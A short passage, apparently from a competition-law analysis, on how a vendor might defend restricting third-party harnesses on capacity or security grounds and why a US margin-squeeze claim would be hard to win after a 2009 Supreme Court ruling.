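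Even then, the vendor could try to justify the restriction on capacity or security grounds. It would need evidence that restricting harnesses protected the service and that usage limits alone would not have worked as well. A margin-squeeze claim would be harder to win in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2009 largely barred such claims against companies that have no duty to supply their rivals and don't set their retail prices below cost.
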